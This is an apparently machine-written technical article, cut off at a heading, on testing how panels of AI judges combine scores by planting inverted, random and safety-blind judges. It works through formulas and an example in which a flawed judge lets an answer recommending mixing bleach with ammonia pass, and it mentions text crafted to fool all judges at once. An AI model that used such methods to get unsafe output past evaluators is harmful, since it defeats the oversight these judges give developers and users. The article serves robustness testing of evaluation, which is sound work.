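# Testing a panel of AI judges by planting deliberately flawed ones: inverted, random and safety-blind judges

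## Panels of AI judges and the reason for planting a bad one

An AI judge is a language model prompted to assess another model's output. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which count overlapping words, miss most of what makes an answer good. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) classifies judges' assessments as scores on a scale, yes-or-no answers, choices between two outputs, or picks from a list. When an evaluation relies on one judge, that judge's errors directly affect the result. Many evaluation systems therefore send each output to several judges and combine their assessments. The combining step can itself go wrong, and one way to test it is to add a judge with a known flaw.

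### One answer, five judges

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get a stain out of a bathtub. The answer is clear and well organised, but its third step is to mix bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner, which gives off a poisonous gas. Five judges read the question, the answer and a *rubric*, the written instructions for what to assess and how to score it. Under this rubric, judges give one overall score from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), safety is one of the criteria, and the pass mark is 3. The judges give scores of 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4.

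The five judges are a *panel*, a set of judges that score the same items. The *aggregator* is the rule or fitted model that turns their five scores into one verdict. Here the mean is 2.6, the median is 2, and three of the five judges scored the answer below the pass mark. The answer should fail, and it does whether the developer uses the mean, the median or a majority vote.

In *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), a judge has three parts: the underlying model, the rubric, and a parser, the code that extracts a score from the model's text. If the model refuses or returns malformed text, the parser typically records a zero, which the table of scores doesn't distinguish from a zero given for a bad response. *ROPOLL* gives different models the same rubric, whereas *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) gives each of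 ten judges its own rubric, for qualities such as truthfulness, clarity and creativity. Only one of the ten mainly assesses safety.

### Why panels replaced single judges

In early 2024 most evaluations with AI judges relied on one large model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) objected that models tend to prefer their own outputs and that GPT-4 was expensive. They replaced it with three smaller models from three companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5), combining the judgments by vote when answers were marked right or wrong and by averaging when they were scored from 1 to 5. They measured agreement with human graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the panel scored 0.763 and GPT-4 scored 0.627. On a set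 of hard chatbot prompts, GPT-4 ranked another version of itself second, while human voters had ranked that version fourth. The panel also cost seven to eight times less to run.

Two other results weaken the case for the panel a little. GPT-4's kappa rose to 0.725 when its prompt included an instruction not to overthink, so part of the gap between GPT-4 and the panel came from the prompt. On another question set, Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel it belonged to (0.873 against 0.867).

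Panels of AI judges are now used in general benchmarks, medicine, education and safety research. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark, which measures whether a model sticks to a given document, uses three judges from three developers. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) reports that this is because models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average. In medicine, *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) compared a ten-member panel with the majority view of seven physicians on which facts a clinical summary contained. On one system's summaries, the panel's agreement with that majority view (kappa) was 0.81, against 0.67 for a single physician. The panel in *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which scores health agents that talk to patients, came within one point of clinicians in 79% to 93% of cases, with the lowest figure for clinical safety. MagicSchool, an education company, runs 21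 AI evaluators in production and uses panels for the critical cases, according to *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026). In safety research, *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which proposes a safety patch for fine-tuned models, bases every headline result on a majority of three judges.

Some researchers doubt that extra judges are worth adding. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) uses only one judge to save money, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

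### Fixed rules and fitted models

Aggregators come in two families. One is the fixed rule, which applies the same arithmetic whoever the judges are. The vote, the mean and the median are the usual ones, but developers also choose rules that favor accepting or rejecting. The committees in *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) accept a piece of database code only if every judge accepts it. MagicSchool's panels stop and pass an item as soon as one judge passes it, because the company's main problem was false alarms. A single judge that fails everything would block all code under the unanimous rule, and one that passes everything would pass every item it saw under MagicSchool's.

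A fitted model instead estimates from data how much weight to give each judge, called the judge's *trust weight*. Some fitted models learn these weights from labels. Sprejer et al. trained theirs to predict human preference ratings, which they simulated by prompting models. Their best model explained 58% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 50% for a plain average of the ten judges.

Other fitted models need no labels and work from the pattern of agreement between judges. The oldest in common use, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, estimates the true category of each item, good or bad, and an error table for each judge, which shows how often the judge gives each score to items in each category. A recent alternative, *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026), gives each item a hidden quality and each judge a sensitivity, which is how steeply the judge's scores rise with that quality. A judge whose scores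 do not follow the hidden quality ends up with almost no influence.

Without labels, a Dawid-Skene-type model can be fitted only to the judges' votes, and it fits them equally well if the meanings of "good" and "bad" are swapped. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses the interpretation that agrees with the majority vote, which works as long as the majority is sound.

### What accuracy on a clean panel leaves open

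Developers normally check an aggregator by comparing its verdicts with human ones on the panel they have. Such a check can't tell them what the aggregator does when a judge fails. Return to the bathtub answer and add a sixth judge that scores backwards and gives it a 5. (The scores are invented for illustration, and the table is plain arithmetic on them.)

| Aggregator | Five judges: 2, 2, 2, 3, 4 | With a sixth judge that scores 5 |
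|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.6, fail | 3.0, pass |
| Median | 2, fail | 2.5, fail |
| Vote | 3 to 2, fail | 3 to 3, tie |

On the *clean panel*, the panel before anyone plants a judge in it, all three rules fail the dangerous answer in this item. With one bad judge added, the mean passes the answer, the median still fails it, and the vote is tied, so it gives no verdict without a tie-break rule.

Ahn found a similar pattern in real data. When five judges scored 1,600 news summaries, Dawid-Skene and AGORA performed almost equally, with rank correlations to human scores of 0.555 and 0.556. Ahn then added up to eight judges that rated uniformly at random, using sets of 50 items. As the pools grew more uneven, the plain mean and Dawid-Skene lost accuracy, while AGORA stayed about as accurate. The smaller sets explain part of this gap, since Dawid-Skene already trailed AGORA by 0.021 on 50 summaries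 with no random judges. Still, nobody could have predicted the later divergence from the near-tie on the full set.

Developers can't learn how an aggregator copes with a failed judge by watching ordinary use, because nobody knows which judge has failed. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes a panel of three judges that scored the same 1,271 items for, among other things, whether an instruction was benign. OpenAI's o4-mini judged the instruction benign in 92.0% of them, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 32.8%. The paper treats this spread as useful diversity and averages the scores. That may be right, but the same scores could equally come from a panel with one judge that is far too lenient or one that is far too strict, and the average would be the same in every case. Disagreement is also too common to show that a judge has failed. In *Safety Direction Adapter*,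 the three judges were unanimous on only about 22% of labels.

A *planted judge* is one that the tester adds to the panel with a known flaw. Because the tester knows which judge is bad and in what way, and has the clean panel's verdicts on file, they can mark the aggregator's response right or wrong. They can check whether the verdict on the bathtub answer changed and, if the aggregator is a fitted model, whether it cut the sixth judge's trust weight or another judge's. A *contamination test* compares verdicts with and without planted judges over many items.

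If a panel combines its scores with a fixed rule such as a mean, planting a bad judge is mostly unnecessary once the clean scores are known, because anyone can calculate how an extra 5 changes the mean. The effect is much harder to work out for a fitted model, where a new judge changes the weights of all the others.

### Where the idea comes from

Crowdsourcing faced this problem early, because some people paid to label data click at random. The firms that hire them learned to mix in control questions with known answers, and statisticians developed models that detect such spammers from the labels alone. One of these, MACE (2013), which Ahn uses as a baseline, estimates each annotator's competence and spamming habit. A random judge is the AI equivalent of these spammers. Control questions are also used with AI judges. *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories* (2026) built 1,920 cases whose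 correct labels follow from explicit rules to check its evaluators. But control questions test the judges, not the aggregator that combines their verdicts. A contamination test applies the same idea to the aggregator by hiding a judge with a known flaw among the others.

In software testing, fault injection means deliberately breaking a component to see whether the rest of the system detects the failure. Researchers already inject faults into the material that AI judges read. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) measures how well judges distinguish faulty records of an AI agent's work from correct versions of the same records. The correct versions are essential for interpreting the results. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), one judge flagged half of the agent replies that contained an injected fault, but it flagged the untouched versions of those replies at a rate only 16 percentage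 points lower. A contamination test likewise needs a clean panel for comparison, because otherwise errors that the panel would have made anyway could be attributed to the planted judge.

A planted judge provides what software testers call a test oracle, a simple, mechanical way to decide whether an output is correct. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, describes what can happen without one. A length limit meant for judges' one-word replies also cut short the wrong answers that a model was writing for a Turkish test set. As a result, one judge appeared to be 32 points less accurate in Turkish than in English. The gap persisted when the number of items rose from 50 to 500, and again in a controlled experiment. Ballı discovered that it was entirely an artefact only by reading the raw text. Ballı then made a simpler set by changing a number in each of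 50 sentences, and sabotaged it so that 20 of the changes silently failed. Comparing each sentence with its original caught all 20. This fault was in the items rather than in a judge, and catching it depended on having the originals as much as on the sabotage being deliberate. In a contamination test, the clean panel's verdicts serve the same purpose as those originals.

Robust statistics contributed the arithmetic. In Peter Huber's contamination model of 1964, which Acharya and his co-authors apply to judges, each score comes from a mixture:

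score ~ (1 − α) P + α Q

The judge draws each score from P, an honest distribution centred on the true score, with probability 1 − α, and from Q, which can be any distribution, with probability α. The *contamination rate* α is the share of scores that are flawed. In this model a judge can be sound on one item and broken on the next, as when a parser fails occasionally. A planted judge that errs on every item is the extreme case, with α equal to 1 for that judge. In robust statistics, an aggregator's *breakdown point* is the smallest share of bad scores that can push its output arbitrarily far off. One bad score is enough to do this to a mean, but for a median about half the scores must be bad.

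The most pessimistic assumption comes from distributed computing. When a server crashes, it stops responding, and the other servers can work around it. A server with a Byzantine fault keeps responding, but its answers may be wrong in any way, including the most harmful one. Engineers who design for such faults assume nothing about how a bad component will behave and ask only how many the system can tolerate. A simple yes-or-no vote can tolerate bad voters as long as they make up less than half of the total. Acharya and his co-authors point out that work on training models across many machines has used this reasoning for years, with tens to thousands of workers. By their count, panels of judges have between three and thirteen members, so one planted judge can make up a third of the panel.

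### Planted judges, attacked judges and corrupted labels

Planting a flawed judge is different from attacking a sound one. An attacker leaves the judge unchanged and manipulates the text it reads. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) describes "null models" that return the same text whatever the question, yet won surprisingly often on some automatic benchmarks. Because every judge on the panel reads the manipulated text, it may fool several of them at once. Planting a judge leaves the items unchanged and limits the damage to one judge, chosen by the tester. An aggregator could handle a planted judge well and still pass an answer crafted to fool the whole panel, because no sound majority would be left to correct the result.

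Corrupted human labels reach the aggregator through its training, so they can spoil a model that learns from labels but not a vote or a mean. Sprejer and his co-authors tested corrupted labels and distorted judge scores in separate experiments. When they corrupted the simulated ratings, their learned aggregators coped with random noise in 30% of the raters but did badly when half of the raters avoided the ends of the scale, explaining less than 40% of the variance. When they distorted the judges' scores instead, the learned aggregators stayed fairly stable, while the plain average lost up to 40% of its explanatory power. All the distortions in that second experiment kept the judges' rankings intact, so a judge that had become too harsh, for example, still scored better answers higher. The experiment therefore doesn't show what effect a judge that ranks answers backwards would have.

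### Why the three flaws need three tests

In published experiments, Ahn planted random judges, and Acharya and his co-authors planted inverted ones by replacing each score with its opposite on the scale. No published test appears to combine both with a safety-blind judge, and most of the evidence on safety-blindness comes from judges that nobody intended to be blind.

The three flaws call for different responses from the aggregator. An inverted judge gives high scores to bad outputs and low scores to good ones, so its scores still carry information, and an aggregator that detected the reversal could flip them and use them. A random judge's scores carry no information, so the aggregator can do no better than ignore them. AGORA keeps every judge's sensitivity above zero, so it can come close to ignoring either judge but can never flip the inverted one's scores. Both judges disagree with the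 sound judges on many items, which a fitted model can detect. A safety-blind judge scores competently on everything except safety. It agrees with the sound judges on most items, so a model that bases trust on agreement will tend to trust it, and average accuracy may barely change even when the bathtub answer is approved. Rewarding agreement can therefore help an aggregator handle the inverted and random judges but cause it to fail on the safety-blind one.

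## Building an inverted, a random and a safety-blind judge

A contamination test is informative only if the planted judge has the intended flaw, and a language model told to judge badly may not comply. If a judge meant to be inverted scores backwards on only half of the items, its right and wrong verdicts cancel out, and it behaves like a random judge instead. Each construction below therefore includes a check to run before the judge joins the panel.

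### How the flaws differ on a pass-or-fail verdict

Suppose a test set has 500 good answers and 500 bad ones, and judges pass or fail each answer. A sound judge is right 90% of the time on both kinds, so when it passes an answer, the chance that the answer is good rises from 50% to 90%. An inverted judge that is right only 10% of the time is equally useful to anyone who knows it is inverted, because its pass lowers that chance to 10%. A pass from a judge that flips a coin leaves the chance at 50%.

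Information theory measures this usefulness in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a balanced yes-or-no question. If a judge is right with probability p on good and bad answers alike, each of its verdicts carries

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits about the correct label. This comes to 0.53 bits when p is 0.9, 0.53 again when p is 0.1, and zero when p is 0.5.

Crowdsourcing researchers make the same distinction between human annotators. In *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, Raykar and Yu (2012) add the share of positive items an annotator labels correctly to the share of negative items labelled correctly, and subtract 1. A perfect annotator gets 1. A spammer, whose labels don't depend on the item, gets 0. A malicious annotator, who flips the labels, gets a negative number. Their "spammer score" is the square of this number, so an annotator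 who flips every label gets the same score as a perfect one. They don't count malicious annotators as spammers, because models such as Dawid and Skene's can detect the flipping and reverse it.

A random judge corresponds to Raykar and Yu's spammer and an inverted judge to their malicious annotator, though Li, Ling and colleagues (2020) point out in *GPM* that an annotator may invert answers because they misunderstood the task. Other papers use different terms. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review, calls malicious annotators adversaries. *GPM* calls anyone who answers seriously less than half of the time a spammer, whether their other answers are random, repetitive or inverted.

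A safety-blind judge fits neither category. Raykar and Yu's basic model assumes that an annotator's error rates are the same for every item with the same true label, which isn't true of a safety-blind judge. Suppose 100 of the 500 bad answers are bad only because they are unsafe, like the bathtub answer. These make up the *safety slice*, the test items on which safety decides the correct verdict. A judge that ignores safety but is otherwise right 90% of the time treats these as good answers and passes 90 of them, so it is right on only 10% of the slice.

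| Judge | Right overall | Correlation with the true label | Bits per verdict | Location of the errors | Agreement with a sound judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 0.80 | 0.53 | Spread evenly | 82% |
| Inverted | 10% | −0.80 | 0.53 | Spread evenly, on nearly all items | 18% |
| Random | 50% | 0 | 0 | Spread evenly | 50% |
| Safety-blind | 82% | 0.65 | 0.33 | Half of them on the 100 unsafe answers | 76% |

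(All of these figures are the author's own calculations for the invented test set. They assume that two judges' errors on an item are independent.)

The inverted judge's low agreement with sound judges makes it easy to identify, but the safety-blind judge agrees with them only six percentage points less often than another sound judge does. An ordinary, slightly weaker judge that made the same number of errors, scattered over the whole set, would also be right 82% of the time and agree with a sound judge 76% of the time, and it would carry 0.32 bits of information. The safety-blind judge and the weaker judge differ only in which items they get wrong, so an aggregator that doesn't know which items involve safety can't directly tell them apart.

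### The inverted judge

On a scale from a to b, the inverse of a score y is a + b − y. Acharya and colleagues write this as K − y because their scale starts at zero. The bathtub example uses a 1-to-5 scale, so its formula is 6 − y. Using K − y with K = 5 would turn every 5 into a 0, which isn't on the scale.

The tester also has to choose which score to invert. Acharya and colleagues inverted the benchmark's reference score, which came from trained human annotators in one dataset (HelpSteer 2) and from GPT-4 in another (UltraFeedback). This requires a label for every item. It also produces a judge more harmful than any real one is likely to be, since it needs the right score for every item to give the opposite.

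A *mirrored judge* inverts the scores of an existing judge, so it needs no labels. Ahn planted two of these at a time, each reflecting one judge's ratings around the midpoint of the scale. How wrong a mirrored judge is depends on how accurate the original was. The 14 judges in Ahn's candidate pool had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.57 with human scores on news summaries, so their mirror images would have correlations of −0.40 to −0.57. Inverting the human scores would give a correlation of −1. Judges described as "inverted" in two different tests could therefore differ greatly in how wrong they are.

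If the original judge is still on the panel, its score s and the mirrored score 6 − s always add up to 6. In a mean, the pair has the same effect as two constant scores of 3, so the tester has in effect also removed a sound judge. The tester can avoid this by mirroring a judge from outside the panel.

Mirroring can also change how harsh the judge is. Many judges give mostly high scores. If the original averages 4.2, its mirror image averages 1.8, so the planted judge is both backwards and very strict, and an aggregator might be reacting to either. To avoid this, the tester can reverse the ranking instead, by sorting the items by the original judge's score and assigning the same set of scores in the opposite order, with ties broken at random. Scores of 5, 4, 4 and 3 become 3, 4, 4 and 5, where the 6 − s formula would have given 1, 2, 2 and 3.

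The remaining option is to reverse the rubric, and there are two ways to do it. One is to renumber the levels so that 1 means excellent and 5 means bad, then record the scores as if the numbering were unchanged. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tested how renumbering affects judges. It kept each level's definition but reversed the numbers, converted the resulting scores back to the original scale and compared them with the judge's first set. A second run with the ordinary numbering measured how much the judge's scores varied anyway. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement after the reversal was never better than agreement between the two ordinary runs, and no judge was completely unaffected, probably because models still partly treat a high number as a good score. An inverted judge built this way would be somewhat less inverted than a mirrored one.

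The other way is to reverse the criteria and tell the judge to reward answers that are false, confusing or dangerous. The published evidence on whether judges would comply is indirect and not encouraging. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), one small model (Mistral-7B) wrote pairs of answers, one meant to satisfy a given rubric and the other to violate it, and another (Qwen2.5-7B) judged both. Its verdict should have flipped within every pair, but did so in only 37.7% of them. The experiment changed the answers and kept the rubric, some answers may not have satisfied or violated the rubric as intended, and larger judges may well do better. Still, if a judge often fails to notice that an answer has been reversed, it can't be relied on to follow reversed criteria.

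A model given reversed criteria may also refuse to apply them to dangerous answers, for example by declining to give top marks to instructions for making poisonous gas. If the parser records the refusal as a zero, the answer gets about the same score an honest judge would give it. The planted judge would then be inverted on harmless items and roughly correct on dangerous ones, which is almost the opposite of a safety-blind judge.

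The tester can check any of these versions by correlating the judge's scores with true scores on a labelled sample. The correlation should be clearly negative. Without labels, the tester can use the judge's average rank correlation with the other judges, which Ahn calculates to measure how uneven a panel is. A mirrored judge's average should be about as far below zero as the original judge's is above it. If a reversed rubric gives a correlation near zero, the tester has built a random judge.

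### The random judge

A judge is random if its chance of giving each score doesn't depend on the true quality of the answer. On a five-point scale, if it gives 30% of the excellent answers a 4, it also gives 30% of the terrible ones a 4. The scores need not be evenly spread. As *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) explains, MACE, the crowdsourcing model mentioned earlier, allows for uneven scores by giving each spamming annotator a separate set of probabilities for the possible labels. An annotator who always chooses the same label is an extreme case of this unevenness.

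The simplest random judge draws each score uniformly from the scale, as Ahn did. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) added as many as nine fake ratings per item, drawn the same way, to human ratings of search results. It divided them among invented annotators who each had, on average, as many ratings as a real one, so that the number of ratings wouldn't reveal which annotators were fake.

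A harsher version of the random judge gives either the lowest or the highest score, chosen by coin flip. Acharya and colleagues flipped a separate coin for each attribute, so an answer could get the top score for correctness and the bottom score for coherence. On a 1-to-5 scale, uniform random scores and coin flips both average 3, but the standard deviation is 1.4 for uniform scores and 2 for coin flips (own calculation).

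Neither version carries information about individual items, but both can still shift the panel's scores as a whole. If the sound judges average 4.2, a judge that averages 3 pulls the panel's average down, and the tester may mistake the effect of this strictness for the effect of randomness. The tester can avoid this by shuffling a real judge's scores across items, which keeps the exact number of 1s, 2s and so on but breaks their link to the answers. Shuffling also imitates a plausible software bug that attaches a judge's scores to the wrong items. The shuffle should cover the whole test set, because if the tester shuffled easy and hard questions separately, the scores would still carry information about which group an item came from.

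*Probabilistic Multigraph Modeling for Improving the Quality of Crowdsourced Affective Data* (2017), a paper on people's emotional responses to images, is a close precedent. It simulated ten spammers at a time, each labeling 50 images. The spammers chose labels at random but in the same proportions as the whole population of annotators, so no one could have identified them from label frequencies alone.

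A random judge is different from an imprecise one. In a control experiment, Acharya and colleagues replaced judges' scores with the true score plus noise of standard deviation 0.8. All three aggregators they tested became more accurate as more scores were replaced, because scores centred on the truth are informative even when noisy.

Accuracy is a poor check on a random judge. If 90% of the answers in a test set are good, a judge that passes 90% of them at random is right 82% of the time, as often as the safety-blind judge in the table. Correlation works better, but even a random judge will show some by luck. With 50 items, the correlation will fall between about −0.28 and 0.28 in 95% of draws, and with 1,600 items between about −0.05 and 0.05 (the author's calculation). On a small test set the tester should therefore generate many random judges with different seeds, because a single draw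 may be noticeably better or worse than chance. Discarding the draws that happen to correlate with the truth would bias the test.

### The safety-blind judge

There appears to be no published recipe for deliberately building a safety-blind judge, so the constructions here are proposals. Rubrics that omit safety are common, though. Safety is missing from both HelpSteer 2's rubric (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) and UltraFeedback's (helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness). Acharya and colleagues used both datasets, so their results on them don't show how an aggregator handles a judge that misses safety when the rest of the panel doesn't.

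Deleting the safety criteria from the panel's rubric may not make a judge safety-blind, because other criteria can also cover safety. Sprejer and colleagues have a separate harmlessness judge, but the rubric for their truthfulness judge also puts unsafe medical and legal misinformation in its lowest band. Deleting the harmlessness rubric would leave that penalty in place. It would also remove penalties for excessive apologies and clumsy refusals, which have little to do with danger.

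A judge whose rubric doesn't mention harm could still reasonably fail the bathtub answer as unhelpful, because the cleaning method would poison the user. To prevent this, the rubric has to define the remaining criteria narrowly, for example by defining helpfulness as whether the steps would remove the stain.

Alternatively, the tester can keep the rubric and add an instruction to disregard safety. The wording can follow Sprejer and colleagues' truthfulness rubric, which instructs the judge not to penalise tone or usefulness, because other judges cover those. Saying that another judge handles safety gives the model an innocent reason to comply. However, mentioning safety may make the model pay more attention to it.

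The score-level version avoids the question of compliance. The tester writes a safe twin for each unsafe answer, identical except for the dangerous part, and has a sound judge score both. Then

- for an item outside the safety slice, the planted judge's score is the sound judge's score;
- for an unsafe answer, it is the score that the sound judge gave to the safe twin.

The safe twin of the bathtub answer could replace the ammonia-based cleaner with water. If a judge gives the original a 2 and the twin a 4, the safety-blind judge gives the original a 4. Giving every unsafe answer a 5 would take less work, but the judge would then give a 5 to badly written unsafe answers and would no longer be competent on everything except safety.

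Refusals also belong in the slice. When a chatbot rightly declines to explain how to make a weapon, safety is the only reason the answer deserves to pass, so a safety-blind judge fails it as unhelpful. Because the judge passes dangerous answers and fails correct refusals, it behaves like an inverted judge on a slice that contains both. Refusals have no safe twin in the sense above, so at the score level the tester has to give them the score that an equally unhelpful reply to a harmless question would get.

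To check a prompted version, the tester runs the same model with the ordinary rubric and with the safety-blind one. Outside the slice, the two sets of scores should agree about as well as two runs of the ordinary rubric do. On the slice, the safety-blind version should pass unsafe answers about as often as the ordinary version passes their safe twins. The ordinary version must also catch most of the unsafe answers, because otherwise the model was already missing them without the new rubric.

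Suppose the ordinary version passes 10% of the unsafe answers and 90% of their safe twins, and the safety-blind version passes 60% of the unsafe answers. A completely blind judge would pass 90% of the unsafe answers, 80 points more than the ordinary version. Changing the rubric raised the pass rate by 50 points, or about 63% of that difference.

### Writing the flaw into the scores or into the prompt

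Once a sound judge's scores exist, altering them to create a flawed judge takes almost no computation. Acharya and colleagues have released about 28,000 items scored by their judges, along with the reference labels, and anyone could use these to build inverted or random judges without running a model. Prompting a model to be a flawed judge requires the original questions and answers, and one model call per item for each version of the prompt. Altering the scores also produces exactly the intended flaw, whereas the strength of a prompted flaw depends on how well the model complies and can only be measured afterwards.

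Prompted flaws are more realistic. A model with an altered rubric keeps its other habits, such as favoring long answers, and may share them with the sound judges, while a judge made by inverting the true scores has no such habits. This matters most for aggregators that learn from patterns of agreement, since shared habits also produce agreement. The score-level safety-blind judge also keeps all of the original judge's habits, but if the original is on the panel, the two will agree perfectly on most items because they differ only within the slice. As with mirroring, it is better to start from a judge outside the panel.

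Changing the scores directly is usually enough to create an inverted or random judge. A safety-blind judge is worth building in two ways, by prompting a model to ignore safety and by changing the scores. After measuring how blind the prompted judge is, the tester can make the score-level judge equally blind and compare how the aggregator handles each. If the results differ, something else about the prompted judge is responsible, perhaps a change in how it scores ordinary items.

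### Setting the severity

Few judges fail on every item, so the tester will often want a milder flaw. Under Huber's contamination model, the planted judge mixes flawed and honest scores, and the flaw's severity is α, the share of scores that are flawed. For a safety-blind judge, α is the share of the safety slice on which it ignores safety.

Li and colleagues similarly describe a human annotator as answering seriously with some probability and otherwise drawing answers from a separate distribution. For each item, the tester has to use either the flawed score or the honest one, not an average of the two. Averaging 70% of an honest score s with 30% of its inverse, 6 − s, gives 0.4s + 1.8. Better answers would still get higher scores, so the average would only narrow the range to 2.2–3.8 without inverting the ranking.

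The table applies this method to the pass-or-fail example (own calculations).

| Severity α | Inverted judge: right, bits | Random judge: right, bits | Safety-blind judge: right on the slice, right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90%, 0.53 | 90%, 0.53 | 90%, 90% |
| 25% | 70%, 0.12 | 80%, 0.28 | 70%, 88% |
| 50% | 50%, 0 | 70%, 0.12 | 50%, 86% |
| 75% | 30%, 0.12 | 60%, 0.03 | 30%, 84% |
| 100% | 10%, 0.53 | 50%, 0 | 10%, 82% |

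Inversion behaves oddly as severity rises. At 50% the judge carries no information at all, and beyond that point it becomes informative again. A judge that inverts 25% of its verdicts has the same error rates as one that answers at random 50% of the time, so on pass-or-fail verdicts no aggregator could tell them apart. A tester who wants to know how an aggregator handles inversion has to set the severity well above 50%. (On a five-point scale the two mild flaws do differ, because inversion turns a 5 into a 1 and a random draw can turn it into anything.)

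A published contamination rate can describe one judge or the whole panel, so it needs careful reading. Acharya and colleagues kept three judges and corrupted individual scores across all of them, at rates of up to 50%. If a third of all scores are bad and they are spread at random, two or more of the three judges will be wrong on the same item about 26% of the time. If one judge is completely flawed and the other two are sound, a third of the scores are still bad, but two judges are never wrong on the same item (again, own calculation).

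Their nominal rates also understate the corruption. When they corrupted a judge's scores, they also replaced its existing parser failures with bad scores, so the true rate is f + (1 − f)r, where f is the judge's natural failure rate and r is the nominal rate. For most judges the difference is small, since the average failure rate was 0.6% on HelpSteer 2 and 3.4% on HelpSteer 3. But the smallest judge, Gemma-4B, failed on 33% of the HelpSteer 3 items, so a nominal rate of 30% means that 53% of its scores are bad. These failure rates can also help in choosing a realistic corruption rate, at least for parser faults.

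### Related faults in published tests

Several other faults in the same experiments are easy to confuse with the three flaws above. The most common in practice is probably the all-zero score left by a parser failure. A judge that gave only zeros would carry no information, so it would be a spammer in Raykar and Yu's sense, although its scores would look nothing like a random judge's. Its correlation with other judges is undefined because its scores never vary. Zero also isn't a valid score on a 1-to-5 scale, so a developer can remove these zeros before they reach the aggregator.

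A judge that gives every answer the maximum score is the opposite case. Acharya and colleagues include it in their theory as a model of sycophancy, the tendency to praise whatever one is shown, but it isn't one of the four kinds of corruption they tested. Like a safety-blind judge, it passes every unsafe answer, but it also passes every other bad answer, so it is much easier to notice.

The tests did include scores far outside the scale, made by adding 10 and a random, occasionally enormous amount to the true score. A mean does worst in these cases. They are of little relevance to a panel whose parser rejects impossible scores, since a simple range check would stop nearly all of them.

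Sprejer and colleagues' order-preserving distortions, which include moving all of a judge's scores up or down, are among the mildest. They lose no information as long as different scores stay different, so an aggregator can undo them by learning how the judge uses the scale. If a shift pushes scores past the top of the scale and the parser cuts them off, the best answers all receive the same score and the differences between them are lost.

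## Expected damage to votes, averages and medians

Votes, means and medians are fixed rules, so the tester can work out the expected damage from a planted judge before running the test. If the measured damage turns out very different, either the planted judge lacks the intended flaw or the sound judges behave differently from what the calculation assumed. (The calculations are the author's own except where a source is named.)

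### What each flaw does to a mean

Suppose N judges score an answer from 0 to K, and m of them are inverted. If every sound judge gives the true score y, every inverted judge gives K − y, and the mean is

((N − m)y + m(K − y)) / N = (1 − 2m/N)y + (m/N)K

If fewer than half of the judges are inverted, the multiplier of y is positive, so better answers still get higher means. But the means move towards the midpoint, which narrows the gaps between them. On a 1-to-5 scale, where the inverse of y is 6 − y, one inverted judge among five changes the mean from y to 0.6y + 1.2. A perfect answer gets 4.2 instead of 5, and a terrible one gets 1.8 instead of 1.

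The effect on verdicts depends on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 3, verdicts stay the same in this noise-free case because 3 is the midpoint of the scale. With a pass mark of 4, an answer needs a true score of 4.67 to pass, and with a pass mark of 2 it needs only 1.33. Two inverted judges compress all the means into the range from 2.6 to 3.4, so no answer reaches a pass mark of 4, even though the ranking is still perfect.

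When half of the judges are inverted, every answer's mean score is the midpoint, and when more than half are, the ranking reverses. In an appendix, Acharya and colleagues say the mean is already past the midpoint when 30% of judges are inverted. But the formula then gives 0.4y + 0.3K, which is still on the same side of the midpoint as y. Their simulation corrupts judges at random, so the mean could pass the midpoint in a draw where more than half are corrupted, but it doesn't in the average draw.

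Inverted judges also make the ranking less reliable, because they shrink the differences between answers' mean scores without reducing the noise. If the judges' errors are independent and equally large, the mean of N judges, m of them inverted, ranks answers about as precisely as the mean of (N − 2m)²/N sound judges. With one inverted judge among five, that is 1.8 sound judges.

A random judge has a milder effect on the expected mean than an inverted one. If its scores average c, the expected mean is (1 − m/N)y + (m/N)c. One uniform random judge among five gives 0.8y + 0.6 on the 1-to-5 scale, half the shrinkage an inverted judge causes. But a random judge also adds noise. If the sound judges' errors have a standard deviation of 0.8, a panel with one uniform random judge ranks answers about as well as 2.2 sound judges would. If the random judge instead flips a coin between 1 and 5, the figure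 falls to 1.6, so such a judge harms the ranking slightly more than an inverted one.

Replacing a sound judge with a safety-blind one does not change the mean score of safe items, provided both judges score those items the same way. On an unsafe item, replacing m of the N judges raises the mean by (m/N)g, where g is how much higher a sound judge scores the answer's safe twin than the answer itself. If sound judges give an unsafe answer 2 and its safe twin 4, one safety-blind judge on a panel of five raises the unsafe answer's mean from 2 to 2.4, and three are needed to reach a pass mark of 3.

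The original bathtub answer was a closer case, with scores of 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4. If an inverted judge replaces one of the judges that gave it a 2, the new score is 6 − 2 = 4. A safety-blind judge in the same place also gives 4, the score of the safe twin. Either replacement raises the mean and the median to 3 and makes the vote 3 to 2 in favor, so the dangerous answer passes under all three rules. With a uniform random judge instead, the answer passes under the mean 40% of the time and under the median or the vote 60% of the time. In the earlier example, where an extra judge joined this panel and gave a 5, the answer still failed under the median. Replacing a judge does more damage than adding one because it also removes a sound vote.

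### A five-judge vote

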